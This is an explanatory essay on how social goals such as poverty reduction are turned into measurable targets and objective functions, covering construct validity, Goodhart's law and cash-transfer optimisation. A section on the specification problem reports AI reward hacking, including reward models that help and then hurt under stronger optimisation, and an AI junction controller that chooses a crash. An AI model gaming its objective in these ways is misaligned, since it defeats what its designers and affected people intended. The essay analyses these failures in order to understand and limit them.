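# Turning Social Problems into Tasks for AI: How Problem Formulation Distorts Goals Such as Poverty Reduction

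## From a social goal to a task a machine can optimise

Problem formulation means restating a practical or social goal as a question that data and an algorithm can answer. Governments want to reduce poverty, hospitals want to look after their sickest patients and firms want to hire good staff, but a computer cannot work on any of these goals directly. Machine learning uses patterns in past records to estimate some quantity for new cases, so a person must first choose the quantity. An optimisation algorithm needs a formula whose value it can raise or lower, which a person must also write.

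In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) give the example of an employer who wants good sales staff, perhaps personable ones. Personability is hard to record and sales figures are easier to monitor, so the employer defines a good applicant as one with high predicted sales. Past salary would be an equally convenient proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters), but according to *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) it would build existing gender and racial pay gaps into the definition of quality. Passi and Barocas argue that the fairness of a project often depends as much on how the problem is formulated as on the model. Most ethical scrutiny of algorithms, however, starts later, with the behaviour of the finished model.

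### The steps between "reduce poverty" and a payment

Suppose two agencies both set out to reduce poverty. The agencies are invented, but their choices are ordinary ones.

| Step | What it settles | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The change people want | Reduce poverty | Reduce poverty |
| Construct | The thing they care about but cannot observe directly | A low standard of living | A lack of basic security |
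| Operationalisation | The measurement procedure that stands for the construct | Household spending per head, set against a poverty line | A score built from savings, debts and steadiness of work |
| Target variable | The recorded quantity that a model learns to predict | Spending reported in the last national survey | Whether a household fell behind on rent within a year |
| Objective function | The formula whose value an algorithm makes as high or as low as possible | Expected number of households below the line | Risk facing the most exposed household |
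| Decision rule | How a prediction becomes a decision | Enrol everyone whose predicted spending is under a cut-off | Caseworkers review the riskiest households each month |
| Action | What then happens to people | A monthly cash payment | Debt relief or an emergency grant |

The two agencies can disagree about the same family without either making a mistake. A subsistence farmer who borrows money to plant a cash crop may earn more but become more vulnerable, a trade-off that Spicker, in *Definitions of poverty*, takes from the development economist Paul Streeten. The first agency would record progress, while the second would record a new case.

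The terms "construct" and "operationalisation" come from the quantitative social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought them into the study of algorithms because, in their view, computer scientists tend to conflate the two. A team that labels a column of income figures "poverty" will find it hard even to ask how far those figures differ from actual poverty. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, which they apply to income as a proxy for socioeconomic status.

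As a measure of status, income has good face validity, or plausibility, since it ranks a chief executive above a barista. Its content validity, or coverage of everything that belongs to the construct, is weaker, because it ranks an artist with a fortune but a small income too low. Convergent validity is agreement with other sound measures, and income would partly disagree with a fuller measure that included wealth and education. Discriminant validity concerns contamination by other things, so if income tracked gender perfectly, something would be wrong with the measure. Predictive validity is the power to forecast related facts that the measure leaves out. Hypothesis validity is support for what researchers already have reason to believe, such as that people of low status have worse health, though rich students with low incomes weaken that pattern slightly. Consequential validity covers what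 happens to people once somebody uses the measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) has since applied this checklist to language models that serve as judges.

The conventional measure of poverty compares a household's income or spending per head with a line derived from the cost of adequate nutrition. Critics object that it misses important dimensions of poverty and often differs from people's own sense of how they are doing. *Measurement of Poverty and Poverty of Measurement* (1994) answers that these critics confuse a measure of poverty with a measure of well-being. This defence is reasonable, but it holds only for someone who has already chosen to define poverty narrowly.

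Even income has to be calculated by some procedure. In a case that Jacobs and Wallach retell, Human Rights Watch reported that Britain's Universal Credit benefit system totalled a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window, and the system would then calculate the benefit from a monthly wage of £2,000. The developers might have caught the error before it cost anyone money if they had checked that the figure stayed the same whatever day the window opened.

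The target variable has to represent the chosen measure using whatever records exist. Passi and Barocas point to arrests, which often serve as a proxy for crime. Because arrests are a racially biased record of crime, a model trained on them learns the bias too. The test data usually have the same bias, so the model's accuracy score looks fine. A poverty model trained on a household survey that missed home-grown food would learn that error in the same way, and its accuracy score would not reveal it.

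Changing the objective function can reverse who gets help, even when everything before it stays fixed. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) discusses subsidies for households that face income shocks, such as a sudden loss of wages. One sensible aim is to minimise the sum of all households' risks of serious financial trouble, which is the expected number of households in trouble. Another is to minimise the largest risk, which protects the worst-off household. In an imaginary example, a single subsidy could cut one household's risk from 90 to 80 per cent or a second household's from 50 to 10 per cent. Helping the second household lowers the sum from 1.4 to 1.0, while helping the first lowers it only to 1.3, so under the first aim the subsidy goes to the second household. Under the other aim it goes to the first household, because helping the second would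 leave the largest risk at 90 per cent. Abebe and colleagues report that the two aims can in some cases rank households in exactly opposite orders of priority.

A prediction also changes nothing until somebody acts on it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for recommending employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored it. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that a data-driven advising scheme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. That scheme's design included the action to be taken, which was advising students. Liu and colleagues add that agencies often use prediction to ration a scarce resource when increasing the supply might do more for the underlying goal. If the problem is formulated with a fixed budget, adjusting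 the cut-off changes who receives the resource but cannot increase the supply.

### Why careful definition does not settle the matter

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, thought it impossible to find the right statement of a social problem and then hand it over to be solved, because stating the problem already favours a solution. They called social problems "wicked" to set them apart from problems with a clear statement and a recognisable solution. Poverty was one of their examples. If poverty means low income, a person who blames low income on a weak economy has already begun to recommend economic policy, and a person who blames it on a lack of skills has begun to recommend schooling. Rittel and Webber concluded that it makes no sense to speak of "optimal solutions" to social problems "unless severe qualifications are imposed first".

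An objective function is such a qualification. Once someone has written it, an optimum exists, but only relative to that function. Rittel and Webber go further and deny that social policies can be meaningfully correct or false. This seems too strong if it implies that all formulations are equally good, because the Universal Credit calculation was wrong on any understanding of a monthly wage.

The word "poverty" is itself ambiguous. Spicker counts twelve senses of it in the social sciences, among them unmet need, limited resources, inequality, dependence on benefits, lack of entitlement, exclusion and unacceptable hardship. These senses overlap, but they can disagree about who is poor and whether poverty has fallen. A woman with no income of her own in a comfortable household is poor if poverty means limited resources, but may not be if it means low consumption. If poverty means inequality,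 it falls when the rich become less rich, even if no poor person gains. Spicker uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance to argue that each sense is like some of the others, but that they share no "essential core".

Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, call such ideas Ballung concepts. The philosopher Otto Neurath used the term, from a German word for a congested area with blurred edges, for most everyday concepts. They describe three ways to represent one, each with a drawback. A researcher can keep a single precise feature and drop the rest, but then results don't carry over to studies that kept a different feature. A table of indicators preserves more of the meaning but usually ranks only some cases. If one country does better on schooling and another on nutrition, there may be no fact about which is poorer. Or the researcher can merge the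 indicators into one index, but then the weights strongly affect the result in ways that are easy to miss. The Hamilton scale for depression allots up to four points for suicidality and up to six for insomnia, so a drug that only helped patients sleep could improve the score.

An algorithm that must pick one best allocation needs a complete ranking. The table loses the least information but does not supply such a ranking, so there is constant pressure to use the single feature or the index instead. This need not be a problem. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who says the need to select "is neither an embarrassment, nor a unique difficulty". It also discusses a proposal by the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, who define poverty as clustered disadvantage and want a society where it is unclear who is worst off. That goal is intelligible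 and even attractive, but it fits badly with an objective function that begins by finding the worst-off household.

### How practitioners choose a target

Passi and Barocas studied how people make these choices at work. One of them spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist on the core team of a large American e-commerce and media company, where he conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of field notes. The project they describe in detail belonged to a subsidiary that collected information about people with poor or limited credit histories who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to dealers. The project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying.

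Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at salary, others at whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They settled on financeability, meaning that the dealer could arrange a loan for the person. Because dealers differ in whom they approve, the task became matching people to dealers. The data scientists then found that few dealers shared their approval decisions, so they turned to credit scores, which dealers rely on. The company had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and those came as ranges that differed between suppliers. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that approval became much more likely above a score of 500. With that threshold the team could sort most of the ranges into two bins, and a good lead was now a person with a credit score over 500. But the range from 476 to 525 included scores on both sides of the threshold, and the best models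 did little better than chance on it. Two months later the company halted the project.

Each move followed the available data, and each had moral consequences. The matching version gave almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, while people with credit scores below 500 might never reach one under the credit-score version, even though dealers may have financed such people before. Passi and Barocas do not call the first version fairer, because it would also reproduce any prejudices in the dealers' past decisions. The staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one low credit score from another and no longer mentioned the original aim of better leads. This is one commercial project, chosen because the work of formulation was especially visible in it, though the researchers report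 similar dynamics in others at the company.

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in one-hour interviews with fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each participant discussed a past project and then worked through a hypothetical one, choosing a target for "academically at-risk" students or for patients with high "medical acuity". "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand. Participants described starting with the data they had and adjusting the target until it met five criteria well enough: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, modest resource needs, and portability to other sites.

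The adjustments were often ingenious. One participant had few proper reading test scores, so they used pupils' performance on an early software lesson as a proxy and checked it against the scores they had. Guerdan and colleagues call this bridging. Another combined two outcomes (composing) by treating the gap between students' actual grades and the grades predicted from their test scores as "work ethic". A third refined the definition of an animal disease with a vet over 20 or 30 rounds, and accepted that a tenth of cases would still be mislabelled. Borrowing a formulation from earlier work (piggybacking) could go badly. A developer of essay-scoring software adopted the field's standard accuracy metric and got a model that almost never gave top marks, while some students resubmitted their essays dozens of times to try to get them.

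The fifth strategy, swapping one outcome for another, shows most clearly how pursuing predictive performance can change a goal. A participant who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. Kidney function was so closely tied to biomarkers already in the data that the model may have been predicting little more than its own inputs. The participant tolerated this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more if the model were used in a clinic.

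Participants generally treated validity as flexible, while several had hard cut-offs for predictive performance. One would proceed only if a model scored at least 0.7 on a standard scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because performance can be reduced to one number, while validity requires a judgement over several kinds of evidence. At least some participants did take validity seriously. One abandoned an accurate model for coeliac disease after realising it had learned only from patients who already looked ill to a doctor, and so could not be trusted for patients in general. The sample is small, comes from the researchers' own professional networks and relies mostly on recollection, but its central finding agrees with what Passi and Barocas observed directly. Guerdan and colleagues recommend leaving room for improvisation but having teams set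 a minimum standard for each criterion before they start, so that validity does not slip a little with every revision.

Technical training does not seem to be enough to ensure that people formulate a task well. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, asked 37 students, all with at least one earlier course in machine learning, to describe the prediction task behind a real social problem. In the group that chose organ transplants, some wrote that the task was to decide who should receive an organ, and others that it was to predict who would. A model can learn from hospital records to predict who would receive an organ, but its predictions are a good guide to who should receive one only if the hospitals were already choosing well.

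### The case for formalising, and the case against

Abebe and colleagues give the best argument I know of in this literature for formalising social goals despite these problems. They argue that the alternative is often vagueness, which also harms people.

A rule that social workers must act in the "best interests of the child" lets them consider circumstances that no formula could anticipate. It also leaves important choices to people whose reasoning nobody else sees and whose biases may go unchecked. An algorithm can't use such a vague rule, so somebody has to decide which outcome to predict and how much risk counts as high. Once those decisions are written down, other people can challenge them.

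In United States bail hearings, for example, the legal question is whether a defendant will flee or violently hurt someone before trial. Some risk tools instead predict any missed court appearance, including those caused by a lack of transport or a mistaken date. Critics could identify this substitution because the tools had a definite target, whereas a judge's unspoken notion of risk would have been much harder to determine. More than a hundred civil rights organisations came to oppose the tools in their current form or raise serious concerns about them.

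The argument has a gap, which Abebe and colleagues acknowledge. Whoever formalises a goal has to make a choice, but they can make it in private. The car-loan company's threshold of 500 was explicit, yet the borrowers it affected had no say in it. Jacobs and Wallach add that when a dispute about values becomes a dispute about mathematics, it is harder for the people affected to join. The benefit of formalising therefore depends on the choice being published and on someone having the standing to object.

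The other objection is that the formula tends to leave out values that are hard to quantify, and what stays tends to depend on which data are cheap and available. Abebe and colleagues worry especially about a drift towards judging individuals, and cite the social scientist Donald Campbell, who urged researchers in 1979 to evaluate alternative policies rather than welfare recipients. In poverty work, for example, an agency with a score for every household in a district can decide whom to help first. But if so many households are poor because wages are low across the whole district, that fact is the same for every household and cannot change the ranking.

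## How raising a measure can lower the goal

A measure can stop fitting its goal once an agency's decisions depend on it. Central banks ran into this in the early 1970s, when they began to fight inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, often most severely for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

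The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later rewording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his original version a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, but gives two reasons why it so often holds. People change their behaviour when a policy gives them an incentive to meet a target. The authorities want to report success, so they may adjust their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others.

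The social scientist Donald Campbell came to a similar conclusion about public services. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). One of his examples was an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in work. Staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

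Both laws predict that a government will lose a reliable indicator. Under Goodhart's law, progress toward the goal may be no worse than before, but Campbell's law predicts that the service will deteriorate too.

### Four ways to lose the connection

Manheim and Garrabrant call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. The policy examples below are invented.

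| Variant | Why the relationship fails | Policy example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors | A ministry rewards the districts with the largest measured fall in poverty, and some of them merely had a lucky survey sample |
| Extremal | Extreme scores come from conditions in which the usual relationship does not hold | Low electricity use usually goes with poverty, but the lowest users of all are owners of empty second homes |
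| Causal | An intervention changes the measure without changing the goal | Richer villages have metal roofs, so a government hands out metal roofs, and incomes stay the same |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims responds to the measure | Households hide assets that would cost them a benefit |

The extremal variant is hard to anticipate. A programme that enrolled the lowest third of electricity users would reach mostly poor households, while one that enrolled only the lowest hundredth could reach mostly second homes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that the breakdown may be invisible while optimisation is weak and may then occur with little or no warning. A successful pilot is therefore limited evidence that a much more selective programme would work.

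In the causal variant, the planner may understand the existing relationship correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a correct model of wind speeds to site windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind. In some cases of the adversarial variant, the authorities create the other party's motive. The name "cobra effect" comes from a story, which may not be true, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more of them than before.

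### When the best scores are partly luck

The regressional variant is the mildest, and a short calculation gives its size. Let V be the true value of something, such as the improvement a programme brings about, and let N be measurement noise independent of V. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, V with variance a and N with variance b. The proxy is their sum, U = V + N.

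Because V and N are independent, the covariance of V with U is simply the variance of V, which is a. The variance of U is a + b. For normal variables like these, the expected value of V at a given score lies on a straight line through zero, whose slope is that covariance divided by the variance of U. At a score of u, therefore:

expected true value = u × a / (a + b)

If the two variances are equal, the slope is one half. A programme that scores 10 points above average then has an expected true value 5 points above average, and the other 5 points are, on average, noise. Symmetry gives the same answer. When V and N have identical distributions, we can't tell from the total which contributed more, so on average each contributes half.

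With noise of this kind alone, a higher score still means a higher expected true value. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since anyone who knows the variances can shrink the scores to correct for the noise. The correction matters most when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a small district scores 10 with a noise variance equal to the true variance, while a large district scores 8 with a noise variance a quarter of the true variance. The expected true values are 5 and 6.4, so an agency that ranked the raw scores would reward the wrong district.

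### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

Leaving something out of a measure can do more harm than noise in the measure does. Suppose a government divides a budget of 10 between cash payments, x, and clinics, y. The true value of the budget is √x + √y, so each extra unit spent on either brings less benefit than the one before. The government measures only √x, the benefit of the cash.

| Cash | Clinics | Measured value | True value |
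|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from 5 and 5 to 10 and 0 raises the measure by 41 per cent and cuts the true value by 29 per cent. This happens even though nobody has cheated and the benefit of cash is measured without error. If a government started with 1 and 9, the measure and the true value would both rise at first, so early evaluators would conclude that the measure was working well.

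Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what such omissions mean for pay. They began with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills tested.

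In the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. The burden on the worker depends only on total attention, so moving an hour from one task to the other makes the job no harder. The job has no value if the unmeasured task is neglected entirely. The worker is also willing to work up to a point without a bonus. Under these assumptions the opponents are right, because the best contract that pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured performance is one with the bonus set to zero.

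Any bonus, however small, makes an hour on the measured task pay better than an hour on the unmeasured one. The worker then spends every hour on the measured task, and the job is worth nothing. Under a fixed wage, the worker doesn't care how the hours are divided and is willing to divide them as the employer asks.

This all-or-nothing result depends on attention being perfectly interchangeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases, in which the worker puts some effort into both tasks. The best bonus rate on the measured task is:

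(B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task makes further effort on the other more costly, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it. The worker's aversion to risk is r, and the variance of the measurement noise is σ². The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus drives out. If the tasks support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger, so the multitask result is not a general reason to avoid rewarding what one can measure. Another option is to divide the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and somebody else does the rest.

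In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a harsher result about AI objective functions that omit something a person cares about. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The machine's objective rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one, and the machine raises that objective as far as it can.

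If this process converges, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes, and so raise the objective further.

The lowest value might be tolerable, so their main theorem identifies when it is not. For any level of well-being, the theorem requires the feasible states of the world that are at least that good to form a closed and bounded set. This roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The objective has a highest value within this set, but the machine can exceed that value by sacrificing a little more of the ignored attribute, provided the attribute can fall far enough. The resulting state must lie outside the set, so it has less well-being than the chosen level.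 The same argument works for every level, so there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be.

Diminishing returns and some technical conditions are enough to bound the sets. In the cash-and-clinics example, the loss stops at 29 per cent only because spending on clinics cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but includes only two of these in the objective. Whichever two the designer picks, optimisation eventually destroys more value than it creates.

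### The specification problem in AI

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, treat such cases as instances of the specification problem, which is the difficulty of giving a system an objective that captures the intention. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the whole alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a system learns from. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

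The problem arises in language models during post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, because developers often use a learned score in place of human judgement. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which optimising such a score more strongly first improved performance on the intended standard and then made it worse. Results in the cash-and-clinics example also improve and then worsen when the budget starts from 1 and 9.

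Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask result to AI. They consider a system that divides its effort among several qualities of its output, only some of which are evaluated. Even though the system's behaviour partly reflects what people want, it puts too little effort into the unevaluated qualities, because the evaluation gives the others extra weight and total effort is fixed. Wang and Huang expect this to get worse as AI systems use more tools, since the number of possible interactions between tools grows faster than the resources available to check them.

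The distortion that Wang and Huang call inevitable can be small. If the evaluation and the true goal have equal influence on the cash-and-clinics budget, cash has its full weight and clinics have half of theirs, so 8 goes to cash and 2 to clinics. The true value is then about 5 per cent below the best possible, but higher than with 1 for cash and 9 for clinics. The theorem compares the outcome with an ideal, so it doesn't show whether the system improves on what came before.

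Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is also limited to objectives that ignore some attribute completely, as Neth pointed out in a 2026 review. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report this criticism in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and look at other kinds of error. They imagine an AI system that controls a railway junction with four settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. If the system's objective matches these values except that it assigns the crash a 1, a strong optimiser will choose the crash.

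Cross and colleagues prove that a single wrong value in the objective can lead to the worst outcome whenever people regard no available state as perfect. The more perfect states there are, the more errors it takes. These results show only what can happen, and many errors would do no harm. For example, if the objective valued the 0.4 setting at 0.5, the system would still make the right choice.

An objective that includes the goal can still fail if it also gives a little credit for a step towards it. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal earns a large reward but sends the agent back to an ordinary state for a long time. If the agent also gets even a small reward for staying at the intermediate step, it can earn the highest average score by staying there. By the same logic, an employment programme that earned a few points for each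 month of training and many for each job found might score best by keeping people in training.

### When optimising a proxy does no harm

Raising an imperfect measure can still be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation between a proxy and a goal does not show that maximising the proxy maximises the goal, but also that stronger optimisation does not always reduce the goal. Some measures, perhaps including a well-chosen measure of extreme poverty, leave out little that matters.

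When a measure is flawed, it can help to optimise it less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign. They argue that a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to end in catastrophe only when the agent is extremely capable. For example, an untrained robot just falls over, but a superintelligent one with a badly chosen objective could drastically change the world. They also prove, under their assumptions, that limiting capability by the right amount both avoids terrible outcomes and produces good ones. An agency that chooses a cut-off for cash payments is far less powerful than the agents in their theorem, so its mistakes are more likely to resemble the 29 per cent loss than a catastrophe.

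Cross and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation by design, for example with a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the best one. In the cash-and-clinics example, with every split equally likely at the outset, a random choice from the top tenth by measured value has an average true value of about 3.75, compared with 3.16 for the top option. Weaker optimisation therefore limits the damage in this example, but using the measure is still worse than ignoring it, because a random choice from all possible splits would average 4.22.

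The distribution of errors also matters, especially how common extreme errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that this distribution determines whether excessive optimisation is useless ("weak Goodhart") or harmful ("strong Goodhart"). The analysis assumed that errors are independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped that assumption.

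Normal distributions have thin tails, so extreme values are very rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the goal and the error are both normal, and the goal varies more than the error, selecting ever higher scores keeps raising the expected goal. When the goal and the error are independent, the expected goal rises in the same proportion as in the calculation above, a / (a + b). But the correlation between score and goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero. They call this benign Goodhart. An agency that finds almost no correlation among its top scorers therefore cannot conclude that choosing them was a mistake.

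Heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are much more common, are more dangerous. If the goal has thin tails, an extraordinary score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge success. When the errors are independent of the goal, the benefit of further selection levels off. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so selection drives the expected goal down to its minimum. Something similar could happen if the districts with the worst health services also reported the most inflated figures. In this case, the goal falls faster when errors have somewhat thinner tails, because a large error then indicates an even lower goal. An agency therefore needs to know both where its errors occur and how large they get. It can rarely observe either directly, so auditing its most extreme scores would be sensible.

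Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are more hopeful about revising the objective. They prove that a machine can keep improving well-being if a person regularly updates its objective to count whatever matters most at the time, provided the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. A government that starts with 1 unit of cash and 9 units for clinics is right to count only cash at first, because an extra unit of cash is worth about three times as much as an extra unit for clinics. At 5 and 5 the two are worth the same, and the government has to stop or change the measure. It can recognize this point only if somebody has monitored the clinics.

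Revising a target often is not enough by itself. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed revised their targets often, but sometimes only to make them easier to predict. *Alignment via Generalization* proposes the more demanding check of testing a system on measures that played no part in its training. An agency that selects households by predicted spending could likewise track their rent arrears or their children's growth, as long as it kept those figures out of the target.

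## Ending extreme poverty as an optimisation problem

Cash is easier to optimise than most social policies, because a dollar given to a household raises its disposable income by a dollar. Improving schools requires finding out what improves them, but getting every household to at least $2.15 a person a day mostly requires finding out which households live on less. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) uses this simplicity to restate the end of extreme poverty as a task for an algorithm, then estimates the cost of the solution in 34 countries where 76 per cent of the world's extremely poor people live.

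According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the economist Susan Athey suggested that her colleague Stefan Wager might know what to do, because he had worked on optimisation and learning problems. Wager consulted Roshni Sahoo, a graduate student in computer science. Their formulation uses a household's traits to determine its cash transfer. An objective function measures the poverty that remains, and a budget limits the total amount transferred.

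### From household traits to a transfer

A simpler calculation gives a much lower cost. If governments knew what every household consumed, they could pay each poor household exactly what it needed to reach the poverty line. The total cost would equal the global poverty gap, which was about 0.08 per cent of world GDP in 2023. But detailed surveys of living standards typically cover between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of a country's people. Surveying everyone would cost too much, and people would have a reason to understate their consumption if payments depended on their answers.

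The algorithm therefore has to work from traits that an official can check, such as household size, schooling, housing, assets and region. Using a survey that recorded both traits and consumption, it learns a rule that assigns a transfer to each combination of traits. The task is to choose the rule t that makes

E[L(Y + t(X))]

as small as possible, while the average transfer E[t(X)] stays within the budget B and no transfer is negative. X stands for a household's traits, Y for its consumption per person, and E for the average over the population. L is the loss, a formula for how bad it is to end up at a given level of consumption.

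Many governments already use a proxy means test, which predicts consumption from similar traits and pays a fixed sum to everyone predicted to fall below a cut-off. It is designed to predict consumption accurately. Sahoo and colleagues instead judge a rule by how much poverty remains after the payments, so they must define poverty in L.

### Three measures and three households

The poverty line in the main analysis is $2.15 a day in 2017 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. It is an updated version of the "dollar a day" line that the World Bank introduced in 1990. The poverty rate is the share of people below the line. The poverty gap is the total amount by which those people fall short of it. The squared gap is the sum of the squared shortfalls, so someone a dollar short counts four times as much as someone 50 cents short.

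These measures belong to a family that the economists Foster, Greer and Thorbecke proposed in 1984. Each measure divides every poor person's shortfall by the poverty line, raises the result to a power α, adds up the results and divides the total by the size of the whole population. Setting α to 0 gives the poverty rate, 1 gives the average gap across the population, and 2 gives the average squared gap.

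The poverty rate is the easiest measure to understand and the most widely used. In *Poverty*, Sen (1976) called it a very crude index and set out to replace it and other measures then in use. Sen described two conditions that a better measure should meet. Measured poverty should rise when a poor person loses income, and also when a poor person gives money to somebody richer. The rate fails both conditions, and the poverty gap meets only the first.

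Consider three one-person households that live on $2.00, $1.50 and $0.50 a day, and a planner with $0.80 a day to give.

| Use of the $0.80 | Consumption afterwards | Households below the line | Total gap | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | $2.00, $1.50, $0.50 | 3 | $2.45 | 3.17 |
| $0.15 to the richest, $0.65 to the middle one | $2.15, $2.15, $0.50 | 1 | $1.65 | 2.72 |
| $0.15 to the richest, $0.65 to the poorest | $2.15, $1.50, $1.15 | 2 | $1.65 | 1.42 |
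| Everything to the poorest | $2.00, $1.50, $1.30 | 3 | $1.65 | 1.17 |

A planner who minimises the poverty rate lifts the first two households to the line and gives the poorest nothing. Minimising the squared gap means giving all the money to the poorest, although nobody escapes poverty. Minimising the plain gap doesn't determine who should get the money, because every allocation that lifts no one above the line reduces the gap by the same $0.80. The poverty rate would even fall if the planner took 15 cents from the poorest household and gave it to the richest of the three.

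The pattern does not depend on these numbers. Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, proved that a planner with perfect information should give money first to the richest of the poor if α is below 1 and to the poorest if α is above 1. If α is exactly 1, any allocation is optimal as long as no one receives more than they need to reach the poverty line.

Minimising the poverty rate can also leave money unspent. In an example from the World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, the poverty line is $1,100 and the budget is $1,000. It costs $100 to lift the richest poor person to the line and $300 to lift the next. The remaining $600 isn't enough to lift either of the others, so a policymaker judged by the rate has no incentive to spend it.

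Sen's own index does not reliably protect the poorest either. It combines the rate H, the average shortfall of the poor as a share of the line I, and the Gini coefficient G, a standard measure of inequality, calculated among the poor:

S = H[I + (1 − I)G]

Lifting the first two households out of poverty leaves only one poor household, so there is no inequality among the poor and the index falls to about 0.26. If the poorest household gets everything, the index is about 0.33. Minimising Sen's index therefore leads to the same allocation as minimising the rate in this example. Bourguignon and Fields showed that, depending on the circumstances, minimising the index can direct money to the richest of the poor, the poorest, or a mixture. Even when a measure responds sensibly to a small change in somebody's income, minimising it can produce a troubling allocation.

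### Why uncertainty favours the poorer household

When the planner cannot observe consumption, who receives an extra cent starts to affect the expected poverty gap. The cent reduces the gap only if the recipient is still poor, so its expected value depends on how likely that is.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the poverty line is $2 a day and a district has two equally large groups. Households with thatched roofs consume anything from $0 to $2.50 a day, with every amount equally likely, so 80 per cent of them are poor. Households with metal roofs consume anything from $0 to $5, again with every amount equally likely, so 40 per cent are poor. On average, the next cent closes 0.8 cents of the poverty gap if it goes to a household with a thatched roof and 0.4 cents if it goes to one with a metal roof.

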